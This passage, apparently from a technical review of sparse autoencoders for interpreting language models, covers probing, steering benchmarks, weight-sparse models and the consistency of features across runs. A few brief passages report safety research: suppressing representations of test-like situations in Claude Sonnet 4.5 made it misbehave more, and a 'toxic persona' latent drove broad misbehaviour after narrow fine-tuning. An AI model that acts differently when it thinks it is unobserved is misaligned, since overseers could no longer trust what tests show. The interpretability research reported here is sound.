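Probing is a practical test of whether latents are useful, although it doesn't intervene on the model. A probe can use either the latents or the full activations to predict, for instance, whether a prompt is dangerous. An SAE calculates its latents from the activations, so the latents can't contain information that the activations lack. The latents could still help by making the information easier to find, especially when there are few labelled examples.

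In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes on SAE latents outperform other methods in four situations where this seemed most likely: too little data, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets. To avoid crediting lucky wins, the team compared combinations of methods with and without SAE probes, and found that including them gave no consistent improvement. Simpler methods also gave similar results to latents in finding mislabelled data and misleading correlations, two uses for which latents had seemed promising.

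Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similarly disappointing result in March 2025 in a post titled *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe on the full activations did this almost perfectly. Probes restricted to a few SAE latents fit the training data but did noticeably worse on unfamiliar prompts. Training SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

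*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) explains how an SAE can lose information that matters for one task without looking worse overall. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one indicating harmful intent and the other indicating the language of the prompt. If one reconstruction distorts only the first coordinate and another distorts only the second, they can have the same error and the same number of active latents, but only the second reconstruction is useful for detecting harmful intent.

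Deshpande then trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small with an extra objective that rewarded preserving whatever a linear probe could read. This reduced the distortion of such probes by about 11 percent without increasing the reconstruction error. But the new SAEs did worse than ordinary ones on a test of whether GPT-2 could still complete sentences with the right name. On a Pythia model, the extra objective also did not improve probes that used only a few latents. So preserving information for a probe, concentrating it in a few latents, and preserving what the model uses are three different goals.

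These results undermine a common practical argument for SAEs, that latents must be close to the model's own concepts because they are useful for detecting concepts. The results don't show that language models fail to use sparse features. A probe is an outside tool, and the full activation may be a better input for it.

### AxBench and the reply

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on two Gemma 2 models. For each of four layers, it took 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE latents. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, and the supervised methods learned from 144 of these texts per concept.

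For steering, a judge gave each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score was their harmonic mean, which gives low scores more weight. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any criterion makes the overall score 0. A response that constantly mentions baseball but ignores the user's question therefore scores 0 overall.

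| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive kind of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not applicable |

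Difference in means is about the simplest method possible. It subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat SAE latents at both tasks. Latents chosen with labelled examples detected concepts far better than latents chosen by their descriptions, but no better than a classifier that only counts words.

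Choosing latents by their descriptions was somewhat unfair to SAEs, since the descriptions came from an automatic method that tends to describe individual tokens and miss broader concepts. Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge this. But the latents chosen with labelled examples were no better for steering, so bad descriptions can't be the whole explanation.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) obtained much better results from the same family of SAEs on the larger model. They ran posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums through it and looked for latents whose activity matched the tags users had given the posts, such as "baseball". They required at least 50 posts per tag, kept only latents with a measurable effect on the output, and used the 50 best matches. Steering with these latents scored close to AxBench's figure for LoRA, but below prompting.

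This is an improvement, but the two papers test different things. AxBench starts with a concept and looks for a latent that produces it. Jørgensen and Hansen start with many latents and many tags and keep the pairs that match best. Their results show that some latents steer well towards some common topics, but a user who wants a particular concept may still find no good latent for it.

The comparison with LoRA is also weaker than it looks. The LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts, which included many obscure ones. Prompting also improved when Jørgensen and Hansen switched to simpler labels, and LoRA might have too, but they didn't rerun it. They also say AxBench used a single steering strength for all latents, but the AxBench paper reports choosing one for each concept. Choosing a strength for each latent, as Jørgensen and Hansen did, is therefore unlikely to explain much of the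 improvement.

SAEs with about 10 active latents steered the model roughly as well as SAEs with many more. If steering worked because a sparse code isolates the model's own units, the level of sparseness should probably have made more difference.

### Influence without a unit

A successful intervention shows that a direction influences the output, but not that the direction is one of the model's units. Suppose later layers measure how formal a text is along a direction u, and a latent's direction d has an overlap of 0.6 with u. Adding 10d to the activation raises measured formality by 6. Any other direction with the same overlap would raise it equally, including one that mixes formality with politeness and sentence length. A researcher who measures only formality can't tell these directions apart.

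Adding a large enough multiple of even a random direction can change a model's behaviour. A random direction in Gemma-2-2B typically overlaps with the formality direction by about 0.02, so adding 300 times the random direction could also change formality by 6. Jørgensen and Hansen set their latents to values between 100 and 575. Their steering results depended on the label attached to each latent, so the effect of random directions can't explain them, but a claim based on one impressive demonstration would need a comparison with a random direction of the same size.

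AxBench provides evidence that steering success is a poor sign that a direction is a basic unit of the model's computation. Difference in means steered better than SAE latents, yet few people would argue that the difference between two average activations is such a unit. That difference probably mixes the concept with whatever tends to accompany it.

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Like an SAE's encoder direction, a probe's direction probably has to compensate for correlated features, so it may differ from the direction along which the model represents the concept.

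Comparing a latent's direction d with nearby directions would give stronger evidence that d is a unit. If later layers read d as a unit, tilting it slightly should weaken the intended effect and start to produce unrelated ones. If a range of nearby directions works equally well, the SAE has found a useful region of the space, but the exact direction comes from the SAE's training.

### What a latent's weights can show

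Researchers can also predict a latent's effects from the model's weights, without using any text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiply each latent's decoder direction by the weights that turn the model's final activations into scores for possible next tokens. This shows which tokens the latent would promote if the layers in between didn't change its signal. One latent in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen". Liu and Deng also multiply the encoder direction by the input embeddings to see which tokens would activate the latent.

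Liu and Deng count a latent as semantic if its top tokens have similar spellings and embeddings and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the latents in the Gemma models met all three criteria, but that share mostly reflects the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set at each criterion's median in one layer. Whatever the latents in that layer were like, 12.5 percent of them would pass if the criteria were unrelated, and 50 percent if the criteria were identical.

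In Llama-3.1-8B, latents in early layers correspond to input tokens and those in late layers to output tokens. A description based only on the texts that activate a latent would miss this difference.

To check their predictions, Liu and Deng ablated 100 semantic latents per layer and measured how much the score changed for the token that each latent should promote most. As a control for each, they ablated a non-semantic latent that was active at the same position and had an equally large effect on the activation. The semantic latent changed the score more than its control in 88 to 100 percent of pairs. Typical changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for the semantic latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

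This confirms that the predicted effect persists through the layers in between, which was not guaranteed. But the test was bound to favour the semantic latents, because the token was chosen to suit them. The control latents might have had equally large effects on other tokens or on the model's attention. Liu and Deng argue that many latents without a clear set of tokens do have such roles.

### Models trained with sparse weights

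All of these interventions depend on an SAE trained after the language model was finished. A more radical approach is to build sparsity into the model itself, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025). They trained small language models on computer code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron was therefore connected to only a few others.

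Sparse weights don't imply sparse activity, because a neuron with three connections can be active all the time. But they do let researchers trace what each neuron is connected to, much as Lin and colleagues could trace the loop between Kenyon cells and APL.

For each of several simple tasks, the team removed as much of the model as they could while keeping it able to do the task. The remaining parts were about 16 times smaller than those left in ordinary models with the same overall performance. In one task the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detected that a quotation mark was present, another indicated whether it was single or double, and an attention head copied that information to the end of the string. The model could still do the task when the researchers fixed everything outside this circuit at its average value, but it failed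 when they removed the circuit.

This is better evidence than any of the SAE results above that a model computes with particular units. The units were neurons and connections that existed before anyone looked for an explanation, as in V1, and the researchers tested whether the circuit was both sufficient and necessary. But they trained these models to be sparse, so the result shows that a language model can work this way, not that ordinary ones do. The team also estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

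### How the laboratories rate sparse autoencoders

After its negative results in March 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority, though it still expected SAEs to be useful for some purposes, such as exploring unfamiliar data. In December 2025 the same team, led by Neel Nanda, argued that attempts to reverse-engineer whole models had made too little progress, and that researchers should choose methods by how well they work on concrete safety problems. That month, however, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma 3 models.

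Anthropic moved much of its work on circuits from SAEs to transcoders, which use sparse latents to predict the output of part of a model from its input. It still used SAE latents when it examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release in 2025. Its researchers looked for latents related to fake or suspicious situations and found that suppressing such representations made the model misbehave more often in some tests.

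OpenAI researchers used an SAE in 2025 to study why training a model to give bad advice in one narrow area can make it behave badly in general. They found a latent that became more active after such training, which they called a "toxic persona". Steering with it could increase or reduce the bad behaviour. Difference in means could probably have produced a similar direction, but only for someone who already suspected that such a persona existed and had collected examples of it. AxBench and the probing studies name the concept in advance, so they don't test whether an SAE can help researchers find something they weren't looking for.

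## Whether the same features appear in a second run

A researcher who steers a model with a latent usually treats the latent as part of the model. If it is, a second SAE trained on the same activations should learn it too. The second SAE's latents will be in a different order, so the test is whether each latent in one SAE has a close counterpart in the other.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

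Suppose that every data point is a weighted sum of at most k elements from a dictionary of m. Write the elements as the columns of a matrix A and the weights as a list a, in which at most k of the m numbers are nonzero. Whether the data determine the dictionary depends largely on the *spark condition*:

$$Aa = Aa' \;\Rightarrow\; a = a' \qquad \text{for all } a, a' \text{ with at most } k \text{ nonzero weights}$$

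This means that no data point has two different sparse codes. If one did, the difference between the codes would have at most 2k nonzero weights, and adding up the elements with those weights would give zero. So the condition holds exactly when no element in any group of up to 2k is a weighted sum of the others. The horizontal, vertical and diagonal arrows from the first section meet the condition for k = 1, because no two are parallel, but not for k = 2, because the diagonal is a weighted sum of the other two.

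Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that, with enough varied data, the spark condition makes the dictionary unique except for the order and scale of its elements. Any method that rebuilds the data exactly from k elements at a time must then find the same dictionary, even an overcomplete one. They were partly interested in the brain, where an area that receives a sparse code through a few fibres might recover the original code by learning.

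The amount of data needed for a guarantee can be very large. One of their theorems assumes k + 1 random examples of every possible set of k active elements. With 16 elements and three active, that is 2,240 examples. With 16,384 elements and 64 active, as in a typical SAE, it is about 10¹⁸². Far less data might still determine the dictionary, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extended the guarantee to noisy data. Errors in the recovered dictionary grow in proportion to the noise, and the guarantee allows less noise when the elements are harder to tell apart. If the assumed dictionary is somewhat too large, the guarantee may still cover some of the original elements.

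Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, applied the theory to Top-k SAEs. Their argument requires an SAE with no reconstruction error whose encoder recovers any sparse code from the activation that code produces. Real SAEs always leave some error. The argument also requires the activations to be sparse sums. Klindt and colleagues argue that they should be if a few hidden variables generate each input and the network's task depends on all of these variables. These assumptions are a reasonable starting point, but they include much of what SAE researchers want to show.

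The theory still helps predict where runs will disagree. They are most likely to disagree on rare features, for which there is little data, and on features crowded into a few dimensions, where the spark condition fails.

### How many latents two runs share

Paulo and Belrose trained two Top-k SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 latents. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both, and only the random starting weights differed. An algorithm then paired each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A pair counted as a shared feature only if both rounds produced it, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

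By this standard, the SAEs shared 42 percent of their latents. The 30 percent figure mentioned earlier comes from larger SAEs, with about 131,000 latents, on Llama 3 8B. Pairing each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other SAE instead gave almost the same result. Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 for predicting when it was active. Its partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10.

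In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found much higher agreement on GPT-2 Small, where 94 percent of latents had a close counterpart in another SAE of the same size. Paulo and Belrose point out that these SAEs were smaller than theirs and used the standard ReLU design. In their tests, smaller dictionaries and the ReLU design both increased agreement.

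Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be broken down further). Agreement between runs was 94 percent, so their objection has little to do with uniqueness in this sense. To test completeness, they inserted latents from an SAE with 1,536 latents into one with 768. The larger SAE had 657 latents with no close counterpart in the smaller one, and adding such latents tended to reduce the smaller SAE's error. So the smaller SAE had missed some information altogether, such as a feature for the phrase "make sure".

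A second SAE was trained on the decoder directions of a first one to test whether latents are atomic. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. With about four parts per latent, it explained 55 percent of the variance in the directions. The best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5 percent of a random vector in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The latents clearly have parts in common, but almost half of the variance is unexplained, and the result doesn't show that GPT-2 itself builds its representation of Einstein from these parts.

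### The case for putting consistency first

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should prioritize consistency between runs. Without it, researchers have to interpret each new dictionary from scratch and can't easily replicate one another's findings. A common reply is that SAEs only need to be useful. Song and colleagues accept this for early exploration, but not for claims about causes or safety.

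They measure consistency as the average similarity between paired decoder directions. Top-k SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M reached 0.80, which they present as evidence that high consistency is achievable. This result is closer to 42 percent than it sounds. If half the pairs were identical and the other half had a similarity of 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7. They also chose the training settings that gave the most agreement.

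As the theory predicts, agreement was higher for more common latents, with an average similarity of 0.51 for the rarest and 0.96 for the most common. Similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of their descriptions at 8.3 out of 10 for the closest pairs and 1.7 for the most distant.

The version published a year later, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), recommends that researchers routinely report consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Barez and colleagues recommend the same in their survey and note that often fewer than half of an SAE's features persist across seeds.

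### Samples from a longer list

Low agreement between runs might only mean that the dictionaries are too small. If a model has a million features and an SAE has room for 30,000, two runs could find different features that are all real.

The data don't fit the simplest version of this idea, in which every feature is equally likely to be found. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs, about 35 percent of latents appeared in only one. If every latent had a 42 percent chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1 percent would be missing from all eight of the others.

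The figures fit better with a mixture in which 38 percent of latents reappear every time and each of the others has a 7 percent chance of appearing in any run. This mixture reproduces both observed figures and implies a list of about 290,000 less common features, from which each run picks about 20,000. If the common features stayed the same, doubling the dictionary would reduce the share of latents that two runs have in common to about 34 percent. Agreement did fall in larger dictionaries, which the equal-chance version can't explain. But the mixture has two adjustable numbers and was fitted to two observations, so the fit is weak evidence. Paulo and Belrose also found that the share of latents unique to one run seemed to level off above zero as they added runs. With a finite list, that share would eventually reach zero, but nine runs are too few to tell whether it does.

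A dictionary that is too large can also cause disagreement. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data that had only 80 features. The best-matching latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but agreement between runs was only 0.77 because the surplus latents could differ from run to run. Feature splitting may also vary between runs. Low agreement alone therefore doesn't show whether an SAE needs more or fewer latents.

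### Different latents in the same subspace

Two runs can also represent the same information with different latents. Suppose a model stores some quantity in a plane. One SAE might cover the plane with three latents pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can represent any point in the plane, but each latent is 60 degrees from the nearest latent in the other set, so their similarity is 0.5 and none match.

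In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 Top-k SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 percent of latents were stable, meaning they had a counterpart in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, with a counterpart in at most 5 percent. The unstable latents spread over fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions they covered in one run also accounted well for the unstable latents in other runs.

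One test of the explanation used artificial data with 80 features in general positions and 20 in a single plane. The SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The theory predicts difficulty with these 20 because any three directions in a plane violate the spark condition.

However, the shared subspace in GPT-2 has an effective dimension of about 60 percent of the full 768. Even a random vector has about 60 percent of its squared length inside a subspace of that size, so the baseline for agreement is well above zero. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that their result doesn't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

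Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though the team removed four times as many unstable latents. They removed more of these because unstable latents are active less often. Unstable latents also tended to respond to the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their descriptions, compared with 11 percent for stable latents.

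This makes the instability less worrying for a broad description of what a model does. It matters more to anyone looking for one rare feature, such as a sign of deception, because rare features are the most likely to change between runs. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) adds that a description of an unstable latent from one run may not apply to any latent in another.

### Some designs agree more than others

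Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on the same layer, all with 16,384 latents. Hierarchical Top-k trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical Top-k | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| Top-k | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
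| Top-k | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

Standard SAEs were the most consistent between runs but explained the least variance at a similar sparsity. Longer training made the Top-k SAEs more stable, but the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8 percent after ten billion tokens.

Paulo and Belrose also found that standard SAEs agreed more than Top-k ones, but Song and colleagues found Top-k among the most consistent. The difference may come from what they measured. In Song and colleagues' standard SAEs, many latents were hardly ever active, and these lowered the average similarity. The models, layers and training settings also differed, so it is probably too early to say that one design is more consistent in general.

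Stability also distinguished trained networks from random ones, which auto-interpretability scores had failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share of latents collapsed. One possible reason is that the SAE had only 16,384 latents, too few to give each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens its own. If the latents mostly detect single tokens, as in Heap and colleagues' random networks, they may detect different tokens in each run.

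### Good scores without the same features

SAEs can score almost equally well on the usual quality measures even when few of their features match. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million activations. On Gemma-2-2B, SAEs trained on 5 million came close to the 500-million version on reconstruction and on probing with a single latent, but only 2 percent of their latents strictly matched those of the larger run. With 50 million activations, 29 percent matched.

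Even two full-length runs would probably fall well short of 100 percent, so 29 percent may be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks. But 2 percent is very low for an SAE that does nearly as well on those tests. A researcher who needs an accurate reconstruction can therefore use much less data, though those scores aren't a reliable guide for naming individual features.

### Why agreement is not enough

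Two runs can produce the same features because they share the same flaw. Principal component analysis gives the same patterns every time on the same photographs, but those patterns match V1 poorly. Similarly, if several SAEs all have too low an L0, they could all learn the same incorrect mixture of features.

An SAE's design can also introduce a shared bias. Hindupur and colleagues show that a Top-k SAE works best when concepts differ in angle and each takes up the same number of dimensions. Language models seem to represent some concepts along a single direction and others, such as the days of the week, as a circle in two dimensions. Several Top-k SAEs could therefore all handle the circle badly in the same way.

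Runs may also have more in common than researchers intended. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used one random seed for every SAE in its first Gemma Scope collection. Other researchers had matched latents between neighbouring layers using these SAEs, so part of the agreement they found may come from the shared starting weights. Paulo and Belrose compared runs trained on identical data in the same order, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Their results show how much the starting weights matter, but checking whether a feature also reappears with different training text, dictionary size and SAE design is a harder test.

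### Repeated measurements in neuroscience

Physiologists routinely check that a neuron gives the same response twice. Tang and colleagues showed each image three times for this reason. Physiologists also exclude recordings that are too unstable to interpret, as Ringach did with about a third of the measurements. Researchers studying language models could similarly leave out SAE latents that appear in only one run, but they should report how many they excluded.

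Nobody expects to find a particular V1 neuron in a second monkey, so experimenters compare populations across animals. Tang and colleagues, for example, compared the share of strongly responding neurons in their two macaques. The equivalent for language models is to retrain the language model itself, as *Features of SAEs are universal* did with nine versions of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. An SAE trained on one version reconstructed the others' activations extremely badly unless the activations were first realigned, so comparing latents direction by direction makes sense only within one model.

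Even in one animal, some cortical neurons gradually change what they respond to over days or weeks, while the animal's behaviour stays much the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. The population may preserve the information while individual neurons change, much as unstable latents can cover the same subspace in different ways. But when a neuron responds differently a month later, the brain may have changed. A trained language model's weights are fixed, so when a latent is missing from the second run, the difference must come from the SAE.
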